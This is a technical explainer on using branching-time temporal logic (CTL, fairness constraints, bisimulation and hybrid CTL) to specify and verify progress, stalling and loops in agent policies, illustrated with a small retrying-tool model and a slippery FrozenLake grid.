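# Specifying and Verifying Loops and Progress in Agent Policies with Branching-Time Temporal Logic

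## How is an agent's behaviour turned into something a temporal formula can describe?

Computation tree logic (CTL) is a formal language for describing what a system will or could do over time. It is a branching-time temporal logic, so it treats the future as a tree of possibilities, and a formula can concern every branch or only one. Computer scientists use CTL mainly in model checking, where a program determines whether a formula is true of a model of a system. Clarke and Emerson presented the logic at a workshop in 1981 and published it in *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (1982). They wanted to use its formulas to derive the part of a concurrent program that coordinates the program's processes. According to the *In Memoriam* for Emerson from CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification, CTL grew directly out of his dissertation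 work under Clarke, as an alternative to Amir Pnueli's linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs rather than a tree.

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule that chooses the next action from what the agent observes or remembers. The policy can be an ordinary program, a trained neural network or a language model. An agent can fail by doing something forbidden, or by running forever without making progress, as when it repeats the same steps, alternates between two states, or retries an action that keeps failing. Checking for this second kind of failure requires exact definitions of "forever" and "progress", so the agent must first be modelled as a mathematical object with states and transitions.

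### The policy and its environment as one system

A policy alone is only a function that gives an action for each observation. What happens over time depends just as much on how the environment responds, so researchers model the two together as a closed system: one transition system with nothing left outside to supply inputs. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, do this for policies that are neural networks. Their policy is a function π that takes the current state s and returns an action π(s). Their environment is a function t that takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of possible next states. A state s′ can then follow s exactly when

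s′ ∈ t(s, π(s)).

The resulting model consists of a set of states and a relation that specifies which state can follow which, and no longer includes actions.

The system branches even though the policy here is deterministic, meaning that it always chooses the same action in the same state. Akintunde and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of FrozenLake, a toy problem in which an agent crosses an icy grid, here with nine tiles in three rows. The agent starts on tile 1 in one corner and must reach tile 9 in the opposite corner while avoiding holes at tiles 3 and 7. Because the ice is slippery, the agent may move in its chosen direction or to the left or right of that direction. On tile 1, the example policy always chooses "down", but the agent may slide down to tile 4, sideways to tile 2, or sideways against the edge. This branching comes from the ice, so improving the policy would not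 remove it.

If the environment also returned exactly one next state each time, the tree of runs from each starting state would have only one branch. Akintunde and colleagues point out that much of the earlier work on neural agents in a closed loop dealt with these simpler systems.

### What a state has to contain

A state must include everything that affects what can happen next. The environment's current state is enough for a policy that reacts only to it, but not for the many agents whose behaviour also depends on memory.

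Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, start from a policy that maps the entire sequence of past observations to an action. They implement it with a hidden state h, a vector of numbers in which the network carries forward what it has retained. At each step a function takes the current observation and the current h, and returns an action and a new h. One run of the system is then a sequence of pairs,

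(x₀, h₀), (x₁, h₁), (x₂, h₂), …

where x is the state of the environment. The possible initial values of h belong to the specification of the system just as the initial values of x do. The formulas that Hosseini and colleagues check refer only to x, since their interest is in what happens in the environment (they remark that adding h to the formulas would be trivial). So memory has to be in the state even when no formula mentions it.

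Suppose an agent retries a failed request but gives up after the third failure. If the model records only that the request has failed, the first and third failures are the same state, and the model contains an endless cycle of retries that the agent would never perform. Adding the failure count to the state makes the three failures distinct and removes the cycle.

### An agent with an unreliable tool

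Take an agent that sends a query to a tool, for instance a search service or a database, which sometimes returns an error. The closed system has six states, and these are its transitions:

- start → query
- query → error, or query → done
- error → query (a retry), or error → menu-open
- menu-open → menu-closed, and menu-closed → menu-open
- done → done

In the six-state version, the agent either retries after an error or enters a settings menu, which it then opens and closes forever. The four-state version removes the two menu states, so the agent always retries after an error.

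In the four-state version, the policy is deterministic and the only branching is at "query", where the tool may succeed or fail. The six-state version also branches at "error", where the agent may choose different actions. This branching could come from a policy that picks its actions at random, or from a deterministic policy that reacts to something the six states leave out, such as the wording of the error message or the number of earlier failures. The transitions are the same in both cases because they show only which steps are possible, not how probable they are.

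### Kripke structures, paths and trees

A model of this kind is usually called a Kripke structure. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) defines it as a triple (S, R, P). S is a finite set of states. R is the transition relation, which must be total, meaning every state has at least one successor. P labels each state with the basic facts (atomic propositions) that are true there. In the tool example, each state can carry its own name as a label, and one can add others, such as "progress" on states considered to advance the task.

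The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same model for robots, but also lists the actions and the initial states. Its example is a robot in an office building, with labels for the room the robot is in and for whether the conference room is occupied. The model requires S to be finite, but the states of a physical robot or a recurrent network are vectors of real numbers. Such systems usually need a finite abstraction, a model in which each state stands for many states of the real system.

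A path is an infinite sequence of states in which each state is a successor of the one before. The four-state version has one path from "start" for each number of failures: the tool succeeds at once, or after one error, or after two, and so on, and then the agent stays at "done". It has exactly one path besides these, on which the tool fails every time:

start, query, error, query, error, query, error, …

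Paths are infinite by definition, so an agent that finishes is usually modelled as repeating its last state forever, as *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) does for programs that terminate. This is why "done" has a transition to itself. That transition is formally a loop, a cycle of transitions that returns to the same state, but it is harmless because it only means that the work is over. A loop can also be the agent's task, as with the robot of Manganaris and colleagues, which goes back and forth between two offices forever because its specification requires it to visit both infinitely often. The query–error and menu-open–menu-closed cycles look no different as graphs, but they are harmful because nothing the user wants happens in them.

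The computation tree of a state contains all paths from that state. The state is the root, its successors are its children, their successors are the next level, and so on without end. In the four-state version, the root "start" is followed by "query", which branches into "error" and "done". Below "error" is another "query" with the same two branches, so the four states produce an infinite tree.

### The operators of CTL

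CTL formulas start from the labels and combine them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and the temporal operators. Each temporal operator pairs A ("on all paths") or E ("on some path") with X (next), F (eventually), G (always) or U (until). Every formula is true or false at a state, and A and E refer to the paths that begin at that state.

| Operator | Reading | True in the six-state version |
|---|---|---|
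| AX f | f holds in every immediate successor | AX query, at start |
| EX f | f holds in some immediate successor | EX done, at query |
| AF f | every path reaches a state where f holds | AF query, at start |
| EF f | some path reaches a state where f holds | EF done, at start |
| AG f | f holds at every state of every path | AG ¬done, at menu-open |
| EG f | f holds at every state of some path | EG ¬done, at start |
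| A[f U g] | every path reaches g, and f holds at each state before that | A[start U query], at start |
| E[f U g] | some path reaches g, and f holds at each state before that | E[¬error U done], at start |

Clarke and colleagues take only the X and U pairs as basic and define the others from them. AF f abbreviates A[true U f], and EF f abbreviates E[true U f]. EG f is ¬AF ¬f, and AG f is ¬EF ¬f. A[f U g] holds at a state s₀ exactly when, for every path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, there is some i ≥ 0 such that g holds at sᵢ and f holds at every sⱼ with j < i. Because i may be 0, the present counts as part of the future, so AF done is already true at "done". The formula also requires g to hold eventually, so a path on which f holds forever and g never does violates it.

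In the tool example, replacing E with A changes whether the formula is true. At "start", EF done is true in both versions because the tool may succeed at the first attempt. AF done is false in both because the tool fails every time on one path, and a single such path is enough to refute it. That path also makes EG ¬done true, as the definitions require.

Now suppose that the tool always fails, so that "query" leads only to "error", and that the agent always retries. There is then only one path from "start", and EF done and AF done are both false. If the tool always succeeds, both are true. In any fully deterministic system, "on all paths" and "on some path" are equivalent for a given starting state, because there is only one path from it. Different starting states may still give different answers.

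### Safety, liveness and progress

Alpern and Schneider treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, and a program has the property if all its paths belong to the set. They use this definition to formalize the distinction between safety and liveness that Leslie Lamport drew in 1977.

A *safety* property requires that some bad thing never happens. Formally, any path that violates the property has a finite prefix whose every continuation also violates it. An example is "The robot never enters the conference room while it is occupied." If the robot enters while the room is occupied, the path up to that moment is enough to establish the violation.

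A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite sequence of states can be extended to an infinite one that satisfies the property. A counterexample must therefore be an infinite path, since no finite record can prove a violation.

Progress is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider give the example of starvation freedom, which requires a process to make progress infinitely often. A log of four hundred failed retries doesn't rule out progress, because the agent may succeed on its next attempt. Urban's lecture slides *Analysis of CTL Properties* (2024) divide liveness into guarantee properties (the good thing happens at least once) and recurrence properties (it happens infinitely often). Finishing a task is a guarantee property. An agent that should keep serving requests needs a recurrence property, which it violates if it stalls, meaning that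 it follows a path that from some point on never reaches a state labelled "progress".

The FrozenLake policy is safe but doesn't guarantee progress. From every tile the agent can reach, all three possible slides avoid the holes, so the agent never falls into one. But on tile 1 the agent chooses "down" and may slide right to tile 2, and on tile 2 it chooses "left" and may return to tile 1. The model allows this loop to continue forever, in which case the agent never reaches the goal. One could object that real ice would not behave so consistently, but the transition relation alone doesn't exclude this path, so ruling it out requires an extra assumption about which paths are realistic.

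Adding a deadline makes reaching the goal a safety property, because a record of k steps without success is enough to show that "the agent reaches the goal within k steps" was violated. Akintunde and colleagues work with bounded formulas like this. They are easier to verify, but someone has to choose k, and an agent that misses the deadline may be slow rather than stuck.

In the six-state version, an agent that has opened the menu can never reach "done", so anyone who knows the model can declare failure after finitely many steps. "The agent eventually reaches done" is still a liveness property, because Alpern and Schneider's definition allows any continuation, including ones the system could not produce. One can't tell that the agent is trapped from the log of a run that ends in "menu-open". One has to look at the transitions, which is a reason to analyse the model as well as watch the agent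 run.

Safety and liveness properties also need different proofs. A safety proof, as Alpern and Schneider note, uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every transition preserves. A liveness proof needs a well-foundedness argument, based on a quantity that falls with each step towards the goal and cannot fall forever. In the four-state version, no such quantity exists for reaching "done", because the agent can go from "query" to "error" and back to "query", and the quantity would have to be lower when the agent returns even though the state is the same.

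## Which formulas say that an agent progresses, stalls or can still recover?

EF done is true and AF done is false at "start" in both versions of the tool example, so neither formula distinguishes the four-state agent, which can always still succeed, from the six-state agent, which may get stuck in a settings menu. Distinguishing them requires a formula that nests one temporal operator inside another.

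### Recovery and traps

AG EF done is true when every state the agent can reach has a path to "done". The four-state version satisfies it, because from "error" the agent can go back to "query" and from there to "done". The six-state version doesn't, because of the menu. Könighofer (2024), in the lecture slides *Temporal Logic + CTL Model Checking*, uses the same pattern for two processes competing for a shared resource. With the initial state in place of "done", the formula means the system can always restart.

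The negation of AG EF done is EF AG ¬done, which is true when the agent can reach a trap, a state from which no path leads to "done". An agent can also stall without being in a trap. If the tool fails every time, the four-state agent never reaches "done", even though a path to it exists from every state the agent visits.

These are the values of the main patterns at "start", with "done" as the only progress state:

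| Formula | Reading | Four states | Six states |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF done | the agent can finish | true | true |
| AF done | the agent finishes on every path | false | false |
| AG EF done | finishing never becomes impossible | true | false |
| EF AG ¬done | the agent can fall into a trap | false | true |
| AG AF done | every path visits "done" again and again | false | false |
| EF EG ¬done | the agent can stall | true | true |
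| AG(error → AF query) | every error leads to another attempt | true | false |

### What counts as progress

AG AF progress requires every path to visit progress states infinitely often. Its negation, EF EG ¬progress, is true when the agent can stall. Whether each formula holds depends on which states are labeled as progress, and in the tool example, changing the labeling alone reverses the result.

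| States labelled "progress" | AG AF progress, four states | AG AF progress, six states |
|---|---|---|
| done | false | false |
| query | false | false |
| query, done | true | false |
| query, done, menu-open | true | true |

With "query" as the only progress state, the four-state version fails because an agent that has finished never sends another query, so success counts as a stall. Adding "done" to the label fixes this, but endless retrying counts as progress because each retry passes through "query". If "menu-open" is added as well, even the agent in the menu passes. The mathematics doesn't determine which label to choose, and a label that counts mere activity as progress will let an agent pass even if it gets no closer to finishing.

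Progress is also often a change between states, which a label on a single state may not capture. An agent that repairs software makes progress when one more test passes than before, but a label can express this only if the state records the earlier result. Suppose the label progress instead marks the states in which a certain fix is in place. An agent that applies the fix, reverts it and applies it again forever satisfies AG AF progress, because it visits a progress state infinitely often.

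For an agent that serves requests, the usual pattern is AG(request → AF response), which requires that on every path a response follows each request. With "query" as the request and "done" as the response, it is false in both versions of the example. It becomes true in both if an error counts as a response too. Könighofer does this for a coffee machine that, once someone has selected ten cups, eventually serves them unless an error occurs:

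AG(ten → AF(served ∨ error))

A machine that reports an error every time satisfies this formula, as does a machine on which nobody ever selects ten cups. The pattern also lets one response satisfy any number of earlier requests.

### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

Researchers in automated planning use nearly the same formulas, but they start from the goal and look for a policy that reaches it. In nondeterministic planning, an action can have several outcomes, and the agent doesn't control which one occurs. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguish plans by how firmly they secure the goal:

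- A weak plan has some chance of success (EF goal).
- A strong plan guarantees success (AF goal).
- A strong cyclic plan works by trial and error. Its executions always have a possibility of terminating, and they achieve the goal if they do (AG EF goal).

The retrying agent in the four-state version therefore follows a strong cyclic plan but not a strong plan, and the six-state agent follows only a weak plan.

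Daniele, Traverso and Vardi (1999), in *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited*, formalized the trial-and-error kind in temporal logic. Their example is a robot that tries to pick up a block until it succeeds, and they accept that such a plan might in principle loop forever. According to D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina (2018), in *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis*, later work replaced AG EF goal with

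A[EF goal W goal],

where W is a weak form of "until" that doesn't require its second part ever to come true. The goal must stay reachable only until the agent reaches it. The two formulas differ for an agent that finishes its task and then shuts down for good. AG EF done is false of this agent, since "done" is out of reach after the shutdown, but few users would call that a failure to recover.

Pistore and Vardi (2007), in *The Planning Spectrum*, use a game to examine whether anything besides the strong cyclic case lies between "some path" and "all paths". A hostile player chooses the outcomes of actions to defeat the goal, a friendly player chooses them to achieve it, and each controls a finite number of steps before handing over. The game corresponds to a weak plan if only the friendly player moves, and to a strong plan if only the hostile player moves. With a strong cyclic plan, the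 friendly player can still win after the hostile player has had one turn. Pistore and Vardi prove that for goals of the form "eventually q", every other order of turns is equivalent to one of these three.

For arbitrary linear-time goals they find eight distinct degrees, and the additional ones matter for tasks that never end. In one of their examples, a robot must build a tower of blocks, but someone may bump the table at any time and destroy it. No plan can guarantee that the tower eventually stands forever if the hostile player has the last turn. But if the goal is that the tower stands infinitely often, and the friendly player gets infinitely many turns, the robot can rebuild it each time. In CTL this requirement reduces to AG EF tower, so the recovery pattern also suits an agent with a recurring task.

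### What CTL and linear-time logic each leave out

A system satisfies a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) if all its paths do. An A in front of the formula makes this explicit. The formula A GF p means that p holds infinitely often on every path, and A FG p means that on every path p holds from some point on. Neither is a CTL formula as written, because the second temporal operator has no A or E of its own.

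A GF p is equivalent to the CTL formula AG AF p. If AG AF p holds, p must occur at or after every point on every path, so it occurs infinitely often. Conversely, suppose p occurs infinitely often on every path from the start. Any path from a reachable state is the tail of such a path, so it must also reach p.

The same rewriting fails for A FG p, which, as Könighofer notes, has no CTL equivalent. The obvious candidate is AF AG p, and a model with three states shows that it demands more. Suppose an agent can wait for approval as long as it likes, then makes one attempt that ends in an error, and then stops:

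- waiting → waiting, or waiting → error
- error → stopped
- stopped → stopped

The agent either waits forever or errs once, so errors eventually cease on every path and A FG ¬error is true. But AF AG ¬error is false, because on the path where the agent waits forever, an error remains possible at every step. Replacing the inner AG with EG makes the formula too weak, since AF EG p is true even of an agent that could keep p forever but may also leave and restore it without end.

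Because the negation of a CTL formula is also a CTL formula, this gap means that CTL also cannot express E GF p, "some path visits p infinitely often". The nearest formula is EG EF p, which only requires a path along which p stays reachable. In the waiting example, EG EF error is true, although no path contains more than one error. For the same reason, CTL has no formula for endless alternation between p and ¬p on one path, as in the agent that applies and reverts its fix. These limits disappear when the closed system is fully deterministic, because "some path" and "all paths" then mean the same thing, and AG AF p ∧ AG AF ¬p describes the alternation exactly.

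LTL, in turn, cannot express AG EF p. The tool example proves this. In the four-state version, AG EF done is true. If the transition from "query" to "done" is removed, so that the tool always fails, the only path left from "start" is the endless retry, which was already a path before. Any LTL formula that was true of all the old paths is therefore still true, but AG EF done is now false, so no LTL formula is equivalent to it. Even an infinitely long log of a single run would therefore not be enough to determine whether the agent was able to recover.

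In the 1980s, Emerson and Joseph Halpern introduced CTL*, a logic that contains CTL and LTL and lets A and E apply to any combination of temporal operators. In CTL*, E(GF p ∧ GF ¬p) means that some execution alternates between p and ¬p forever, and AG EF p means that the agent can always recover, because p can be reached from every reachable state.

### Fairness constraints

Fair CTL, a common alternative to CTL*, keeps the CTL formulas but restricts the paths they range over. The modeller supplies one or more fairness constraints, each a set of states, and a path is fair if it visits every set infinitely often. A and E then mean "on all fair paths" and "on some fair path". This is enough to express the alternation property that plain CTL cannot. If the p-states are one constraint and the ¬p-states are another, a fair path exists exactly when some path goes back and forth between them forever.

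The more usual purpose is to exclude paths that the modeller considers unrealistic, such as the one on which the tool fails every time. One could require the agent to be at "done" infinitely often. In the four-state version, this excludes only the endless retry, and AF done becomes true. In the six-state version, AF done and AG EF done both become true, although the trap is still in the model. No path that enters the menu ever reaches "done", so no such path is fair, and the formulas no longer range over these paths. The constraint assumes that the agent finishes, which is what the check was meant to test. One safeguard is to check that every reachable state has at least one fair path starting from it, since "menu-open" has none.

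A better constraint restricts only the tool, requiring that if the agent sends queries infinitely often, both error and success occur infinitely often. Retrying forever with no success violates this constraint, but a path into the menu satisfies it because it contains only finitely many queries. AF done is now true in the four-state version and false in the six-state version. Because the constraint is conditional, it cannot in general be expressed as a set of states that must be visited infinitely often. D'Ippolito and colleagues write such conditions in LTL and point out that CTL cannot express them.

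The wording of the fairness condition also matters. Planning researchers often call an environment fair if every action the agent performs infinitely often has each of its possible outcomes infinitely often. D'Ippolito and colleagues show the problem with this definition using an agent that must get two coins to show heads at once. It picks both up, flips one and then the other, and starts again if either shows tails. If the results alternate forever between heads–tails and tails–heads, each coin shows both faces infinitely often, so the run is fair by this definition, but the agent never gets two heads. An agent that needs two services to respond in the same attempt could fail in the same way.

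D'Ippolito and colleagues fix this by requiring fairness for each state separately. If the agent performs an action infinitely often *in the same state*, each outcome must occur infinitely often from that state. The alternating coins violate this condition because the second flip always gives tails when the first coin shows heads. They then prove that a deterministic policy in a finite model is strong cyclic exactly when it reaches the goal on every run that is fair in this stronger sense.

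If a policy is strong cyclic, every fair run reaches the goal. An infinite run visits some state infinitely often because there are finitely many states. If the run has not already reached the goal, a path leads from that state to the goal. Fairness ensures that the run also visits the next state on this path infinitely often, then the one after it, and so on up to the goal. Conversely, if all fair runs reach the goal, the goal must be reachable from every state the agent visits on the way, because every reachable state has at least one fair continuation.

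AG EF done is therefore the condition under which an agent that keeps trying eventually succeeds, provided that the environment is fair (a similar result connects it to success with probability one). The proof requires a finite model. If each state includes a count of all failures so far, the agent never returns to the same state, so the fairness constraint never applies and even endless failure counts as fair.

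Whether the fairness assumption is true depends on the tool. It is plausible for a server that is sometimes overloaded. It is false if the query contains a mistake and the agent resends it unchanged, since every attempt then fails for the same reason. The four states don't distinguish these cases, so the constraint removes the endless retry in both, even though the agent really is stuck in the second. Constraints on the agent's own choices are riskier. Suppose that after an error the agent can either retry or ask a person for help, and the modeller requires it to do both infinitely often if it has infinitely many errors. An agent that only ever retries then passes the check, because the modeller has assumed that it will ask.

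### "Eventually" sets no deadline

AF done and AG AF progress set no explicit limit on how many steps the agent may take. In a finite model without fairness constraints, however, AF done implies one. If a path could avoid "done" for as many steps as there are states, it would repeat a state, and the agent could go around that cycle forever without reaching "done". D'Ippolito and colleagues likewise note that strong plans reach the goal in a bounded number of steps.

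Fairness constraints remove this bound. In the four-state version with a fair tool, AF done is true, but the agent may still have to retry any finite number of times. A path with n failures is fair for every n, and it reaches "done" only after 2n + 2 steps.

The problem also arises when an algorithm constructs the policy. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, consider a robot that should walk between an office (o) and a coffee room (c) forever. Their LTL formula for the task is

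GF(o ∧ XF c).

On all paths this is equivalent to the CTL formula AG AF o ∧ AG AF c. The algorithm of Voloshin and colleagues looks for policies with the highest probability of satisfying the formula and chooses one with low cost among them. But a robot that moves at random, giving every permitted action a positive probability, also visits both rooms infinitely often with probability one. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that the policy their algorithm returns for this task may take exponential time to complete a single loop. An observer could reasonably conclude that the robot had stalled, even though it meets the specification.

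They suggest two remedies. One is to add a preference for speed to the cost, so that among the policies that satisfy the formula the algorithm favours those that make the trip quickly and often. This doesn't endanger the task itself, because the formula remains a separate requirement. The other is to put a time limit into the formula. Könighofer does this for a coffee machine that must serve within six seconds, by listing the six moments at which it may do so. In CTL, a limit of two steps looks like this:

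AG(request → AX(response ∨ AX response))

Longer limits add further layers of AX. The four-state agent fails the formula at every limit when "query" is the request and "done" is the response, because the tool may always fail once more. The agent has to change to meet a deadline. If its state records the number of failures, and it gives up and reports the problem after the third, every path from "start" reaches "done" or "gave up" within seven steps, without any fairness constraint.

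## Can a formula say that the agent is back in the same state?

People often describe a stuck agent as "going in circles", meaning that it keeps returning to the same state. The formulas so far don't express this. EF EG ¬progress, for instance, is true when the agent can continue forever without progress, whether or not any state recurs. CTL has no formula that is true at exactly the states the agent can return to. The proof uses a relation between states called bisimulation.

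### Bisimulation

A bisimulation is a relation between states, within one model or across two. Related states must have the same labels. If s and t are related, every successor of s must be related to some successor of t, and every successor of t to some successor of s. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them.

Browne, Clarke and Grümberg (1988) prove that bisimilar states in finite models satisfy the same CTL formulas. Every transition from one state has a matching transition from the other, so any path from one has a corresponding path from the other, with bisimilar states at every step. The result then follows by induction on the structure of the formula.

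Now compare two models in which every state has the single label "retrying":

- The first has one state, which loops on itself: r → r.
- The second is an infinite chain: c₀ → c₁ → c₂ → …

The first model repeats its state at every step, and the second never repeats one. Relating r to every state of the chain gives a bisimulation, since the labels agree and each state's only move leads to a related state. The chain is infinite, so the theorem for finite models doesn't cover it, but the induction is short enough to do directly. The claim is that every CTL formula has the same truth value at r and at all the states cᵢ:

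- This holds for labels, and if it holds for f and g, it also holds for ¬f and f ∧ g.
- Only one path starts from each state, so A and E mean the same thing.
- If f has the same value everywhere, it has that value at the next state too, so EX f is also the same everywhere.
- If g is true everywhere, so is E[f U g], because the present counts as part of the future. If g is false everywhere, E[f U g] is false everywhere.

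A formula for "the agent can return to this state" would have to be true at r and false at c₀, so no such formula exists.

The limit also applies within finite models. Suppose an agent moves from state a to state b, which has the same label, and then stays at b forever. The agent can never return to a, but a and b are bisimilar, so CTL can't distinguish them.

Moving to the richer logic CTL* doesn't help, because the theorem of Browne and colleagues covers CTL* too. They also show that if some CTL* formula distinguishes two finite models, some CTL formula does too. This is consistent with the fact that CTL cannot express "some path visits p infinitely often", because the distinguishing CTL formula can differ between pairs of models, and no single one works for all pairs.

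A formula can use a label to identify a state only if no other state has that label. In the tool example, each state is labelled with its own name, so EX EF query is true at "query" because the agent can return to that state. If each state also records the number of failures so far, without a limit, and the labels stay the same, the resulting unrolled model is bisimilar to the four-state version. EX EF query is therefore still true at every state labelled "query", but the agent never returns to the state "query after two failures".

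### Why finite models often make the gap harmless

As in the argument about deadlines, any path in a finite model must repeat a state. If EG ¬progress is true, there is a path without progress, and the part of it between two visits to the same state is a cycle without progress. Conversely, if the agent can reach such a cycle from its current state without making progress on the way, it can go around the cycle forever, so EG ¬progress is true. In a finite model, then, EF EG ¬progress is true exactly when the agent can reach a cycle that contains no progress state, even though the formula doesn't refer to repetition.

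The path that makes the formula true may be irregular. If an agent can retry in two different ways, it may switch between them without any pattern. It still revisits states, and there is also a path that repeats one fixed cycle.

In an infinite model, a reachable cycle without progress still proves that the agent can stall, but an agent can also stall without repeating a state. For example, suppose a robot covers half of the remaining distance to its charging station at each step. Its distance is 1, then 1/2, then 1/4, and so on, so it never arrives and never occupies the same position twice. An agent that keeps failing and counts its failures without a limit never repeats a state either. Searching for repeated states would miss both cases, but EG ¬progress is true in both.

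A repeated state can prove that the agent has stalled, which a log of failures alone cannot do. If the closed system is deterministic and a finite log of complete states shows the same state twice with no progress in between, the agent must repeat the same steps forever. If the system branches, the repeated state proves only that the agent *can* repeat them forever.

### Naming the current state with hybrid logic

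Hybrid logic adds variables that stand for states. The operator ↓x gives the name x to the current state, and x can then be used like a label that is true at that state and nowhere else. The formula

↓x. EX EF x

means "name this state x; after at least one step, some path leads back to x". The EX is necessary because EF includes the present, which would make ↓x. EF x true everywhere. The formula is true at r and false at c₀, so it separates the two models that CTL cannot. Franceschet and de Rijke, in *Model Checking for Hybrid Logics*, use an equivalent formula as a simple example of what ordinary temporal logics lack.

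In the six-state version of the tool example, hybrid CTL distinguishes several kinds of return:

| Formula | Reading | True at |
|---|---|---|
| ↓x. EX EF x | the agent can return here | every state except start |
| ↓x. AX x | the agent can only stay here | done |
| ↓x. EX(¬x ∧ EX x) | the agent can leave and be back after two steps | query, error, menu-open, menu-closed |
| ↓x. (¬done ∧ EX E[¬done U x]) | the agent can return here without finishing | query, error, menu-open, menu-closed |
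| ↓x. AG EF x | wherever the agent goes from here, it can return | menu-open, menu-closed, done |

The basic formula is also true at "done", where the loop is harmless, so finding harmful loops still requires a progress label.

Hybrid CTL is used mainly in biology. A Boolean network models a cell as a set of genes, each either on or off, with each gene's next value determined by the other genes. Biologists want to know where such a network settles. *Antelope* (Arellano, Argil et al., 2011) presents a model checker for these networks. It uses hybrid CTL because plain CTL has no formula that picks out steady states or oscillations. In hybrid CTL, ↓x. AX x picks out stable steady states, and ↓x. EX EF x picks out attractors of any size.

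*Boolean network sketches* (Beneš, Brim and colleagues, 2023) defines an attractor as a set of states that the system cannot leave. The second formula, ↓x. EX EF x, is too weak for this definition. In the tool example, it is true at "query" even though the agent can leave the retry loop for good. The formula ↓x. AG EF x fits the definition, and it distinguishes the menu, which the agent can't leave, from the retry loop, which it can.

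Huvar, Beneš and colleagues (2026), in *Sketchbook*, use hybrid CTL to find all networks that fit what biologists know about a cell. In a model of sepal development with 21 variables, their tool found 439,296 candidate networks that matched the observed steady states. Adding a condition to exclude networks with attractors that don't appear in the data left 48,352, and the computation took less than two seconds.

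Hybrid logic also closes a gap from the discussion of CTL and LTL, at least for finite models. Kernberger and Lange (2018), in *On the Expressive Power of Hybrid Branching-Time Logics*, show that "some path visits p infinitely often" is then equivalent to

EF ↓x. EF(p ∧ EX EF x),

which means that the agent can reach a cycle containing a p-state. Endless alternation between p and ¬p works similarly:

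EF ↓x. (p ∧ EF(¬p ∧ EF x)).

This describes the agent that applies and reverts the same fix forever. Both formulas fail on infinite models. If every state of the infinite chain is labeled p, its only path visits p infinitely often, but the chain has no cycle for the first formula to detect.

All these formulas concern what the agent could do from a given state. "This particular path never repeats a state" is a different property, because the path that returns to x need not be the one the agent is on. Kernberger and Lange write it as

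EG(↓x. XG ¬x),

where ↓x appears inside a description of a single path. Hybrid CTL doesn't allow this, and they prove that even a hybrid version of CTL* cannot express the property if ↓x may only introduce formulas about states.

### What hybrid formulas cost

A model checker for plain CTL can work from the smallest parts of a formula to the largest, marking the states where each part is true. This method fails for ↓x. EX EF x, because the checker can't mark the states where x is true until x is assigned a state. Arellano and colleagues therefore run the ordinary algorithm once for each state, with shortcuts for certain patterns.

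Franceschet and de Rijke give a bound for a closely related logic. For a formula of length k and a model with n states and m transitions, the running time is proportional to at most

k · (n + m) · nʳ,

where r is the number of ↓ operators nested inside one another. In a model with a thousand states, one ↓ multiplies the bound by a thousand, and two nested ones multiply it by a million. If r has no limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. More expressive hybrid logics cost far more. Kernberger and Lange (2020), in *Model checking for hybrid branching-time logics*, find that for some of them no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the cost as the formula grows.

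These bounds are too pessimistic for the formula ↓x. EX EF x alone, since a standard graph search finds all states that lie on cycles in time proportional to n + m. For more complicated formulas, *Symbolic Model Checking of Hybrid CTL on Coloured Kripke Structures* (Beneš, Brim and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm that represents whole sets of states with compact diagrams and checks many variants of a model together.

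Checking that a specification is consistent before building an agent means finding out whether *any* model satisfies the formula, which is a harder problem. Kara, Weber and colleagues (2009) study this problem for computation trees in *On the Hybrid Extension of CTL and CTL+*. With one variable, it requires doubly exponential time for hybrid CTL and triply exponential time for an extension that allows several conditions on the same path.

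The meaning of a variable also changes on trees. Each node of a computation tree is a state together with the whole history that led to it, so no path ever returns to a node, and ↓x. EX EF x is false everywhere. Variables are still useful for referring to the past. Kara and colleagues give the example

↓x. @root EF(p ∧ EF x),

where @root moves the evaluation back to the root. It means that p was true at some point on the way to the current node (or is true there now). To ask whether an agent can return to a state, one has to evaluate the formula on the transition graph.

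### Recording history in the state

Another approach keeps plain CTL and adds a history variable to the model. This is an extra part of the state that records something about the past but doesn't affect what the agent or the environment does. Each extended state is bisimilar to the state it came from with respect to the original labels, so all formulas over those labels keep their values. New labels can then refer to the record.

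In the four-state version of the tool example, one can add a flag "failed" that is false at first and becomes true when the agent leaves "error". The model grows to seven reachable states, and

EF(error ∧ failed)

is true at "start" because the agent can be at "error" a second time.

To detect a return to *any* state, the history variable can store the set of states the agent has already visited. The label "revisited" is true whenever the current state is in that set. With this variable, the four-state version has nine reachable states. AF revisited is true at "start" because the model is finite, and EF(revisited ∧ ¬done) is true because the agent can repeat a state before it finishes. EG ¬revisited now expresses "some path never repeats a state", which hybrid CTL couldn't express.

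Recording the set of visited states can make the model much larger. Twenty states have more than a million possible sets of visited states, although some may be unreachable. A smaller variant stores only one earlier state and compares later states with it. Model checkers can also use this method to search for lassos.

History variables also help define progress as a change. If the agent that repairs software forever applies and reverts a fix that makes one more test pass, a label for "more tests pass than one step ago" is true infinitely often. If the state instead records the highest number of passing tests so far, a label "new record" is true only the first time. The agent then violates

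AG AF(new record ∨ finished),

as it should. The formula needs "finished" because an agent with finitely many tests can't keep setting new records.

### What counts as the same state for an agent with memory

The complete state of an agent includes its memory, which may never return to an earlier value. An unlimited failure count only grows, and so does the transcript of a language-model agent that appends every message and tool result. Even if such an agent sends the same query forever, its complete state is always new. The formula ↓x. EX EF x is then false throughout the run, just as it is on a computation tree. Deleting old messages can make repetition possible again. A maximum transcript length guarantees an eventual repeat because only finitely many transcripts are possible, but there are usually so many that the guarantee has little practical use.

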